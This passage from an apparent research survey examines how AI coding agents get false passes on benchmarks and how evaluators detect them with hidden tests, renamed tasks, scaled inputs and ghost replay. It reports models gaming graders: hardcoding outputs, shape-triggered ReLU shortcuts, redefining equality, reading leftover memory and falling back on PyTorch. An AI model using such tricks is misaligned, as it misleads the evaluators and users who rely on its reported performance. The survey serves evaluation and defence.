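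SpecBench's results suggest that much of the gap is of this kind. When Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common problem was features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the agents lacked skill.

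Zhao and colleagues then showed agents some tests that combine features. This reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. They conclude that some combinations are simply hard to get right.

The best counterexample is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and against a separate collection of tests from the GCC project. It was not developed on SpecBench, so it cannot have gamed the visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The GCC tests had never checked whether it rejected such programs. An untested, unfinished feature is a simpler explanation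 than reward hacking against the GCC tests, which is how Zhao and colleagues treat the result.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated training runs of a coding model. Runs classed as honest ended with gaps of 8 to 25 points, compared with 33 to 98 for runs classed as hacking. If the size of the gap helped decide the labels, the clean separation between the two groups is partly circular. Even so, the runs classed as honest had gaps that would count as hacking under SpecBench.

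The gap is still useful because it measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality. A buyer of the database needs to know that its joined queries fail, whatever the reason.

### An older name for the problem

Researchers in automated program repair had this problem before language models could write useful code. Their tools search for an edit that makes a faulty program pass its tests. Gabor and colleagues recount an early case in which a program called GenProg had to sort a list and returned an empty one, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order.

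*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) calls a patch overfitting if it passes all the developers' tests but is not a good general fix. It cites one study in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted, and another in which 92% to 98% of patches from three repair techniques did. This happened without any intent to deceive, because the tools searched for any patch that passed an incomplete set of tests, and wrong patches were easier to find than right ones. *ComPass* (2026) still describes overfitting as a significant challenge.

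One remedy is to write many more tests. EvalPlus, a project from 2023, did this for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. It generated new inputs automatically, computed the expected outputs with reference solutions and expanded the test suite about eightyfold. Many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. The original scores were therefore too high but, as with program repair, this doesn't show that the models had cheated.

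### Separating cheating from honest failure

A third set of tests would divide SpecBench's gap into two parts. These tests would check one feature at a time, like the visible ones, but with new inputs. If s_new is the share of them that a program passes, then

Δ = (s_val − s_new) + (s_new − s_test)

The first part measures how much the program depends on the visible tests, and the second measures how badly it combines features. For the lookup-table compiler, nearly all of the 97 points should fall in the first part. For the database that cannot group joined columns, most of the gap should fall in the second. SpecBench has no such third suite, but EvilGenie's random split measures something close to the first part. Four honest programs also failed on that split, so the first part would still include some honest mistakes.

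Another approach is to undo the suspected cheat and score the work again. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent checks orders against delivery records. The score is the share of orders on the agent's list that it has marked complete, and the agent can shorten the list. Three scripted examples had the same score of 100%, the same true progress of 50% and therefore the same gap:

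- An honest agent worked on all six orders but made mistakes in three.
- A second agent did three orders properly and marked all six complete.
- A third did three properly and removed the others from the list.

Kezendirane replayed each set of actions and repaired only the suspected manipulation, by clearing the unsupported completion marks or restoring the missing orders. The honest agent's score stayed at 100%, while the other two scores fell to 50%. The same idea could work for programs. Deleting the stored answers from the lookup-table compiler would destroy its score on the visible tests, whereas the database has no stored answers to delete. The evaluator has to identify the suspected cheat first, and the method cannot distinguish deliberate shortcuts from those taken out of confusion.

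Model judges make this distinction less reliably than the EvilGenie results suggest. Kezendirane tested them on 60 attempts by a small agent. With one set of instructions, a small judge flagged 13 of 14 cheating attempts but also 20 of 35 honest failures. With another set, it flagged no honest failures but only four of the cheating attempts. A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged nine of the 14 cheating attempts and one honest failure. But it flagged none of 25 new cases in which its instructions did not describe the cheat, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly.

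The evaluator can also read what the agent wrote while it worked. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, examined 681 runs that two judges had labeled as reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. An admission like this is strong evidence of reward hacking, but its absence means little, because the other 41% of these runs contained none.

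*Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. Its monitor also checks the code for values copied from the visible tests or for fixed return values. The paper calculates the hacking rate only among programs that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass anything does not appear honest. This leaves out failed attempts to cheat, such as the two hardcoded programs in EvilGenie that failed even the visible tests.

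### Hacking rates in system cards

For the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on capabilities and safety published with the model, Anthropic used hidden tests to measure hacking on coding tasks that invite it. According to Gabor and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time, while a separate classifier flagged 14% of its runs. Both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5.

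The 5% is hard to interpret because the card does not make clear whether it is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. In EvilGenie, for example, six of Sonnet 4's programs on unambiguous problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, which is about 4% of all its attempts but about 9% of those that passed the visible tests. Two of the six were genuine attempts that failed.

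Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) bases its coding figures on impossible tasks instead. It reports that the model hacked less often than any earlier Claude model, with or without an instruction not to hack. This design avoids much of the risk of mistaking honest failures for hacking, because no honest program can pass an impossible task.

It also measures only what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed. The results depend heavily on how the evaluator makes the task impossible. On ImpossibleBench's contest problems, where some tests demand a wrong answer, GPT-5 hacked about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, the rates were 44% and 33%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

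### Which strategies hidden tests catch

Hidden tests are best at catching hardcoded output, provided that the program has no working algorithm to fall back on and the tests stay hidden. But Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, describes an agent that obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the error message the tests checked for. Drawing new tests after each submission would prevent this.

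Hidden tests catch only some forms of reused results and looked-up answers. A program that reads its answers from the visible test file will fail on new inputs, and running the tests in a clean container without a network connection removes access to files and websites that a program might rely on. But a correct fix copied from the web before submission still passes. A result stored in the workspace is also submitted with the program, although it helps only if a hidden test requires that same result.

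Memorized answers pass for the same reason copied fixes do. *Zero2Repo* deliberately took its first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models had very likely seen in training. It renames the projects, but a model may still recognize one and recall its code.

The choice of tests affects whether a partial heuristic passes. Many programs that passed SpecBench's single-feature tests failed its combined tests. In EvilGenie, half of the heuristics that passed the visible tests also passed a random sample of tests.

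Using the evaluator's own copy of the tests is a good defense against grader tampering. The grading software for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding model, discards the agent's version of any file that belongs to the hidden tests, so the agent gains nothing by weakening them. This defense does not stop a program from interfering with the grader while the tests are running, as o3 did when it redefined the equality operator. New inputs also do not prevent test recognition, where a program detects that it is running under a grader.

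## What does changing the surface of a problem reveal?

Changing the surface of a problem shows whether an answer depends on details that should not matter. The evaluator renames the objects in the task, rewords its description or rearranges its code without changing its logic, whereas hidden tests only add inputs. A genuine solution should still work after these changes, but an answer tied to the original names or wording should fail.

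Evaluators use altered problems in two ways. In regrading, the model answers once, and the evaluator grades that answer again on a renamed copy of the task. In re-asking, the model receives the rewritten task and gives a new answer. Regrading leaves little doubt about why an answer failed, but it needs an answer that the grader can apply to the renamed copy, such as a rule or a program. Re-asking works for almost any task, but a lower score can have several causes.

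### Regrading one answer

Helff and colleagues call their version of regrading Isomorphic Perturbation Testing ("isomorphic" means having the same structure). In their train puzzles, the same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing an answer with one stored rule would fail correct answers. An ordinary grader instead applies the answer to the trains and checks only whether the labels come out right, so it also accepts a list of named trains. That list fails once the trains are renamed, while a rule about red cars still gives the right labels.

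Some lists were harder to spot. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of the other named cars up to car10_1. This resembles the rule about red cars, but it identifies the eastbound trains by the names of their cars, so it fits no train once the cars are renamed.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of 250. The table shows the hardest tier. A genuine solution passes under both sets of names, and a shortcut passes only under the original ones. The last column adds genuine solutions and shortcuts to give the score under ordinary grading.

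| Model | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts (of 250) | Score from an ordinary grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

An ordinary grader would have ranked GPT-5 nano, which solved 3% of these puzzles, well above GPT-5, which solved half of them.

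Across all four tiers, GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. With more effort, the model also solved many more of the hard puzzles without shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning against automatic graders, because no model without that training produced any. But two sizes of the open model OLMo-3 had the training and produced no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13 across the benchmark. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

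Renaming also misses some hardcoded answers. A model could list every attribute of each eastbound train ("a short red car and a long blue car, or two yellow cars, or ...") without finding what the trains have in common. This list would pass because renaming doesn't change the attributes' names. To catch it, the evaluator would need to test it on new trains sorted by the same hidden rule.

### Does a weak grader teach a model to cheat?

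Helff and colleagues' training experiment suggests that the grader used in training can affect how much a model's score depends on the names in a problem. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the grader. Under the ordinary grader, scores with and without renaming rose together until about step 250, after which the score without renaming kept climbing and the score with renaming leveled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10, compared with almost none under the renaming grader.

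Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no growth in the share of false passes during training, in a study whose main analyses were fixed in advance. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, with five runs per grader. One group was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests did reward wrong programs, and inspection confirmed that close to half of the 2,821 suspected false passes were wrong code. But the share of false passes stayed flat over 400 steps, and doubling the length of training didn't increase it. The model had also produced the same wrong outputs before training. On new tasks, the group trained with the thorough tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead.

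Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the right product and, on each problem, one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, the figure ended at 16% on average, a change small enough to be due to chance. With a larger learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average and increased in all ten runs.

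This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. During training, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. Training therefore mostly tends to suppress a wrong answer that is accepted on only one problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an accepted wrong answer stopped mattering. That number doesn't fully explain the results, however, because at the two largest learning rates even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common.

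This explanation fits both earlier results. Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, whereas a wrong Python program usually passes the tests of only one task. Li and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and results from a toy model can't show whether it holds for large ones. If they are right, the number of mistakes a grader makes matters less than whether a single trick fools it on every task. In their experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

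### What a lower score can mean

When a model scores lower on a rewritten task, there are three main explanations:

- **Memorization:** the model had stored the answer, or much of the solution, from its training data.
- **Brittleness:** the model can do the task but unfamiliar wording or names throw it off, even if it never saw the original.
- **A harder variant:** the rewriting made the task more difficult, so a person who had seen neither version would also do worse on the new one.

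A drop in score after a task is rewritten suggests that the original score was a false pass only if memorization caused the drop. One way to test for memorization is to apply the same rewriting to tasks published after the model's training. The model cannot have memorized those tasks, so a similar drop on them must have another cause.

### Mathematics problems from templates

The best-known use of re-asking is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, into templates. In an invented example, "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?" becomes "[name] buys x boxes of y pencils and gives away z. How many are left?", with the answer xy − z and the condition that z is no larger than xy. A program fills in new values and computes the new answer, so a model that answered with a memorized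 "19" would now be wrong.

The researchers drew 50 versions of each template to make 50 test sets of 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them. Scores varied widely between sets that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma2-9B's highest and lowest scores were more than 12 points apart. Most models did better on the original problems than on the typical new set, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

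That conclusion was too broad. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that treats the 50 versions of a template as related rather than independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For those four, the added difficulty of larger numbers may be enough to explain the drop.

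The cause of the drop seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably calculation. A small Gemma model recovered when the prompt made it list the given quantities first. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

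Their result does not rule out a real drop in the other 12 models. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 original problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. The newer models that *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested also all scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K.

Rewording alone has less effect on capable models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests with paraphrases, typing errors, odd formatting and other changes. The stronger models handled the surface changes well. All four models failed much more often when the prompt included conflicting instructions, such as a fake command from an administrator, and all did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, but those changes test other abilities. The paraphrases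 keep the original numbers, so a model that recalled a memorized answer would still be right.

### Rewritten software tasks

In software, the evaluator can disguise a whole project. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this to SWE-bench Verified, whose bug reports are called issues. They made four kinds of change:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
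2. A translation layer renames files, functions and classes in everything the agent reads, then converts the agent's commands back to the real names. For example, QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite.
3. A program reorders functions and classes within the relevant files.
4. A model rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

After a change of the third or fourth kind, the researchers ran the project's tests. Tests that had passed still had to pass, and the tests that detect the bug still had to fail. The table gives the original scores and the change in percentage points.

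| Version | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Names changed | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Definitions reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Nearby code rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four changes | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

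These models had seen some of the material. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues showed a model each issue piece by piece, without any code. On more than 65% of the tasks, the model gave a specific detail it had not been shown, such as the affected file or the logic of the repair. On more than 18%, it recalled details of the actual fix or its tests.

It is less clear that memory explains the drop. "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a set of database queries, and any programmer would find the renamed code harder to follow. To check whether the changes themselves made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied all four to 110 tasks published after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both before and after, which is weak evidence that they did not. On SWE-bench Verified, the model had lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would have been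 four or five tasks, which is hard to tell apart from chance.

The amount of work the agent did is more informative. The changes increased the number of actions GPT-5.4-mini took by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. The new tasks come from a different mix of projects, which could explain part of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that familiarity helped a great deal on SWE-bench Verified.

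Familiarity with a project is also different from a memorized answer. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, an agent needed 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix a disguised version, and it submitted the same repair both times. Familiarity with Django had helped it find the code to change in the original version. An experienced Django developer would have the same advantage, and an employer would count it as skill. But a benchmark score that relies on this familiarity overstates how well the agent would do on a company's private code.

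Rewriting the issue can also remove information. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote 381 SWE-bench tasks to resemble the short, casual requests that people send to coding agents. The average solve rate across seven models fell by 6.4 points. When the rewrite kept all the information, the casual style had no significant effect on any of the four models they tested. Removing the description of how the software should behave lowered those models' solve rate on bug fixes by 8.0 points. The realistic requests were therefore harder because they gave the agent less information. Someone who saw only the 6.4-point drop could easily have concluded that the models had memorized the original issue text.

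### Transformed hacking challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain a flag. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns one Python challenge into a family of 24 versions. It renames identifiers, inserts loops, conditions and functions that have no effect, adds misleading comments, or combines these changes. It can also pass the result through an obfuscator, a program that encrypts text and compresses code to make it unreadable. The tool runs a reference solution on each version to confirm that the same attack still works.

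The researchers ran 13 model configurations five times on every version of 16 challenges, which gave 1,040 attempts for each kind of change. They had chosen challenges that earlier models could already solve, so the high score on the originals is unsurprising.

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Identifiers renamed | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
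| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| The same, with identifiers renamed | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% |

The drop in the lower rows looks like added difficulty. In 97.9% of failures, the agent ran out of its budget of 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). It used up its three attempts on wrong flags in only 1.1%. Agents made about twice as many tool calls on the versions with all four insertions as on the originals. They might have solved many more with a larger budget.

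The agents' low score on the obfuscated versions also limits how much of their performance memory can explain, because unreadable code would hardly have stopped agents that already knew the flags. They solved only 28.4% of these versions, and about 19 percentage points of that came from three challenges where the agent only has to run the program it receives.

But a small drop after renaming doesn't rule out memorization. *Reveree* (2026) tested agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. It used 27 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. It renamed each challenge or paraphrased its description, but left the program and its flag unchanged. Scores fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF. On NYU-CTF, they fell by 7.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by as much as 30 for GPT-5.

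The researchers also tested memory directly by asking the models for each flag, given only the challenge description. Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%), while no model produced a complete NYU-CTF flag. So the clearest memorization occurred where renaming had the least effect. One reason may be that picoCTF is easy, and most models solve more than 80% of it with or without renaming. A model that recognizes a renamed challenge can also still submit the flag it remembers, which would fail if the challenge had a new flag.

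The larger drops on NYU-CTF are hard to interpret because the researchers retested each model only on challenges it had solved in a single attempt, so every model began at 100%. Some of those first successes were probably lucky. If an agent solves a group of challenges 80% of the time, rerunning them unchanged would also produce a 20-point drop. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would have shown how much of the drop was luck. The samples were also small. The 18.8-point drop for OpenAI's Codex model corresponds to about three challenges out of 16.

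### Which strategies each form catches

| Strategy | Regrading one answer under new names | Re-asking on a rewritten task |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | Misses a correct rule or program recalled from training | Catches it if the correct answer changes; may miss it if only the wording does |
| Hardcoded output | Catches outputs stored under the old names | Usually misses it if the agent can see the new expected outputs and store those |
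| Reused result | Catches it only if the stored result contains old names | Catches a result from the old version if the new one needs a different result |
| Looked-up answer | Catches labels copied from the task; misses a correct published solution | Makes a published solution harder to find, but accepts it if the agent finds it |
| Partial heuristic | Misses it, because the cases are the same | Catches it only if new values reach a case where the rule fails |
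| Grader tampering | Misses it unless the tampering depends on an old name | Misses it |
| Test recognition | Misses it unless the program looks for an old name | Removes some familiar cues, but the agent may notice others |

Re-asking a question catches memorized answers much better when the facts change as well as the names. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) does this for questions about real code. A language model renames variables and changes constants and input data. The evaluation software then runs the altered program and records the values it produces as the new correct answers. A model being tested gets the question wrong if it recognizes the project and repeats what the original code would have returned.

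## How are speed tests protected against precomputed results?

A speed test has to check that a program's output is correct and measure how fast the program runs, and measuring speed creates new ways to cheat. Timings vary, so the evaluator averages many runs, usually after a few untimed warm-up runs that let the processor reach a steady speed. If all these runs use the same input, a program can compute the result once, store it and return it on every later run. Such caching is common in everyday programming, but here it means that the test times a lookup instead of the computation.

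In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct an example of this. A timing test used the same inputs for warm-up and measurement. The agent's program cached its results during the warm-up, so in the measured phase it only had to look them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. The code looked ordinary, and only someone who knew that the test reused its inputs could see the problem.

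Using a new input for every timed run makes a cache of earlier results useless. The evaluator should prepare these inputs before starting the clock, so that generating them does not add to the program's time. Checking the outputs of the timed runs also helps, because a program can count its runs, do the full computation during the correctness check and skip it afterwards.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

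Most research on this problem concerns GPU kernels. These are small programs that run on a graphics processor and perform an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a large amount of data at once. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run.

KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, has 250 kernel-writing tasks: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). Each task gives the model a working program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for a faster replacement. The grader runs both programs on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs match, allowing for small numerical differences. If they do, it compares the running times. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three warm-up runs and averages ten timed ones. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the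 kernel's time.

The random inputs are mostly numbers between 0 and 1, in arrays of a fixed size. The model's instructions include the code that generates them. This code shows the range of the numbers and the exact dimensions of the array, but the model cannot use it to predict any particular number.

### When random inputs test very little

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of rules for evaluators based on earlier reports of flaws and a review of 17 widely used benchmarks. Applying it to ten of those benchmarks, they found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because its random inputs were not varied enough. Under the checklist, inputs must affect the output and should cover edge cases and different value ranges, data types and memory layouts. A kernel that assumes a grid of numbers is stored row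 by row, for example, may fail when the grid is stored column by column.

Some functions barely depend on their input. Softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, so the mean of those shares is 1/n whatever the numbers were. A program that returns 1/n without reading its input will pass any number of random tests.

Three KernelBench tasks have this property in an extreme form, because their correct output is always zero. One of them lowers every positive number to zero and then raises every negative number to zero. GPT-5.5's kernels for all three tasks return zeros directly, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. With a geometric mean, which Zhang and colleagues use, these three results raise the average speedup over 100 Level 2 tasks by about 14% compared with three kernels that only match PyTorch's speed.

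GPT-5.5's answer of zero is correct for every possible input, and a good engineer would make the same simplification. But the model then gets credit for writing a fast kernel when it wrote none. New inputs cannot fix this, so Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks. They found these tasks by running every PyTorch program with three random seeds on four kinds of input and looking for outputs that never changed.

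### Changing the values but not the shapes

The KernelBench shortcut with the largest speedup relied on the test inputs never being negative. The task was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-5.5's program checked whether the array had the test's dimensions of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. If so, it returned the input unchanged, for a speedup of 374×. Otherwise, it ran a genuine kernel. Extra random draws would never expose this program, because none of them contains a negative number.

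An evaluator who tested it on arrays of other sizes would trigger the genuine kernel and see nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the shapes fixed and change the values. Their hidden test suite runs each kernel on four versions of the inputs:

1. the original numbers
2. the numbers multiplied by 3
3. the numbers multiplied by 0.01
4. the numbers multiplied by −1

A kernel that fails any version counts as incorrect and is excluded from the speed results. The fourth version catches the ReLU shortcut and most of the other failures.

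Another reason they keep the shapes fixed is that human engineers often write a kernel for one array size, because a loop that always runs exactly 64 times lets the compiler produce faster code. A test with other sizes would fail these kernels for a legitimate optimization. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each operation on many combinations of shape, data type and other settings, including 18 for softmax. Either choice is reasonable if the task description specifies which inputs the kernel has to handle.

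Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a submitter could anticipate four fixed versions of the input. This would be easy for ReLU, because the numbers are all positive in three versions (the original and those multiplied by 3 and 0.01) and all negative in the fourth. A program could check the sign of one number, then return the input if it is positive or zeros if it is negative. It would pass all four versions while skipping nearly all the work, but it would fail on inputs with a random mixture of signs.

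### How much of the speedup was real?

Zhang and colleagues also corrected the baseline. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors have units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and one line of code makes PyTorch use them. KernelBench left this setting off, so a submission could beat PyTorch just by turning it on.

The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models tested in May 2026, fell from 1.43× to 0.88× with the hidden tests and the new baseline. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but its slower kernels pulled the average below 1×. Each average covers the tasks that a model solved and uses the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts. Counting only the fastest kernel favors cheating, because one shortcut that passes the correctness check is counted instead of four slower legitimate kernels.

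However, most of the fall came from the new baseline rather than from catching cheating. On Level 2, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. The hidden tests had a larger effect on the single operations of Level 1, where they reduced the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before the new baseline lowered it to 0.90×. The hidden tests rejected at least one previously accepted kernel on 35 of the 250 tasks.

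Some of those rejected kernels probably contained honest mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance by subtracting one large number from another, a well-known source of rounding errors. It was accurate for inputs between 0 and 1 but wrong by up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

The low average also depends on the number format. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on Level 2 against a fair baseline. So the model's kernels could beat PyTorch on average, but the original benchmark overstated their speedup with 32-bit numbers.

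### The shortcuts that remained

After these corrections, 453 kernels still passed every test and ran faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed the code of all 453, and both flagged the same six. The researchers judged four of those to be hacks, or 0.9% of the total. The other two only used a fixed loop length to match the array size.

One of the four was supposed to average a loss over about a billion entries, but it paired the entries with the wrong labels. Because the labels were random, the average came out almost the same. This is a milder form of the softmax problem, since an evaluator can learn little about a billion calculations from their average alone. The evaluator could expose the error by using labels with a pattern or by checking the entries before averaging.

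Another of the four multiplies the numbers in each row one by one and stops when the running product reaches zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, rounding brings the product to zero within about 150 of 32,768 steps. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack, but that is debatable. A product that has reached zero stays there whatever finite numbers follow, so the output is correct for all ordinary inputs. However, the 4.3× speedup depends on the test data and would shrink or vanish if the product stayed above zero. Timing kernels on several kinds of input would reveal this, but the hidden suite times them only on the original inputs.

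The share of false passes may also be higher than 0.9%. Claude alone flagged eight other kernels that simplify the mathematics incorrectly but stay within the numerical tolerance on all four versions. The grader accepted these kernels even though they do not compute the required function, and they are not counted among the four hacks.

For the tasks with the four confirmed hacks, the researchers then asked for new kernels without showing the models the test inputs or exact dimensions. None of the new kernels repeated the shortcuts. This precaution takes little work, though someone has to write a description of the inputs for each task by hand, and the kernels can't use optimizations that depend on a known array size.

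### Correct answers left in memory

New inputs do not help if the correct answers are already in memory. KernelBench's original grader ran the reference solution immediately before the submission. When a program finishes with a block of memory, the system can give that block to the next program without erasing it, so the submission could receive a block that still held the reference solution's output. If the submission then computed only the first half of an array, the second half would already contain the correct numbers, and the whole array would match.

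Memory flaws of this kind became widely known in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that generates kernels and repeatedly improves them. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers who reran some of the published kernels could not reproduce the results. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Zhu and colleagues describe a related flaw in KernelBench, where a kernel could find the correct answer by reading past the end of its own array.

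While training a model to write kernels, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) fixed the problem of reused memory by running the submission before the reference solution, so the correct answer did not exist yet when the submission ran. This order would also have stopped the o3 program that searched the grader's memory for the answer.

The repair works only if each round uses a new input or the grader erases the memory between rounds. Otherwise, the answer from the first round may still be in memory during the second. The new order also lets a submission interfere with the reference solution, for example by altering PyTorch so that both programs return the same wrong output. Running the two in separate processes would prevent this.

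Baronio and colleagues also found a simpler cheat, in which models copied the PyTorch program they were supposed to replace. The training reward for a correct kernel was 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect kernel received nothing, so a copy scored about 1.3. A small model that could rarely write a working kernel often did this. Other submissions wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Stronger models sometimes wrote kernels for the easy steps of a chain and left the computationally heavy step to PyTorch. All these programs can return correct outputs on any input, because PyTorch computes them.

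The researchers responded by giving no reward to programs that contained PyTorch's ready-made functions or the Python keywords used for such fallbacks. This rule is easy to automate, but it bans some harmless code, and a submission may call PyTorch in a way the rule does not cover.

### Ghost replay

Zang and colleagues test directly whether the submitted kernel contributed to the output. Their benchmark covers 210 operations, and the model must write each kernel in Triton, a programming language for kernels. They call the test ghost replay:

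1. Run the submission normally and save its output.
2. Replace the Triton kernel in memory with a function that does nothing.
3. Run the submission again and compare the two outputs.
4. Reject it if the outputs are identical.

One submission for the margin ranking loss function included an unused Triton kernel and got its result from PyTorch's existing version of the function. Random inputs would never expose this, but ghost replay does, because the output stays the same when the kernel is disabled.

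Randomizing the inputs changes the data a program runs on, while ghost replay disables the program's kernel and reruns it on the same data. The two methods catch different errors. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut would fail both, because it returns its input without using the kernel. The kernel with the rounding error would fail only the randomized-input test, because disabling it changes the output. Ghost replay should also catch a cached result if the cache survives until the second run, because the program would return the stored output even with its kernel disabled.

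A changed output shows only that the kernel contributed something to the result. In another submission, for the Huber loss function, a Triton kernel did the first part of the calculation and PyTorch did the rest. Disabling the kernel changes the output, so this program passes ghost replay, and Zang and colleagues had to catch it by scanning the source code for forbidden calls. A submission could also do all the work in PyTorch and use its kernel only to copy the result.

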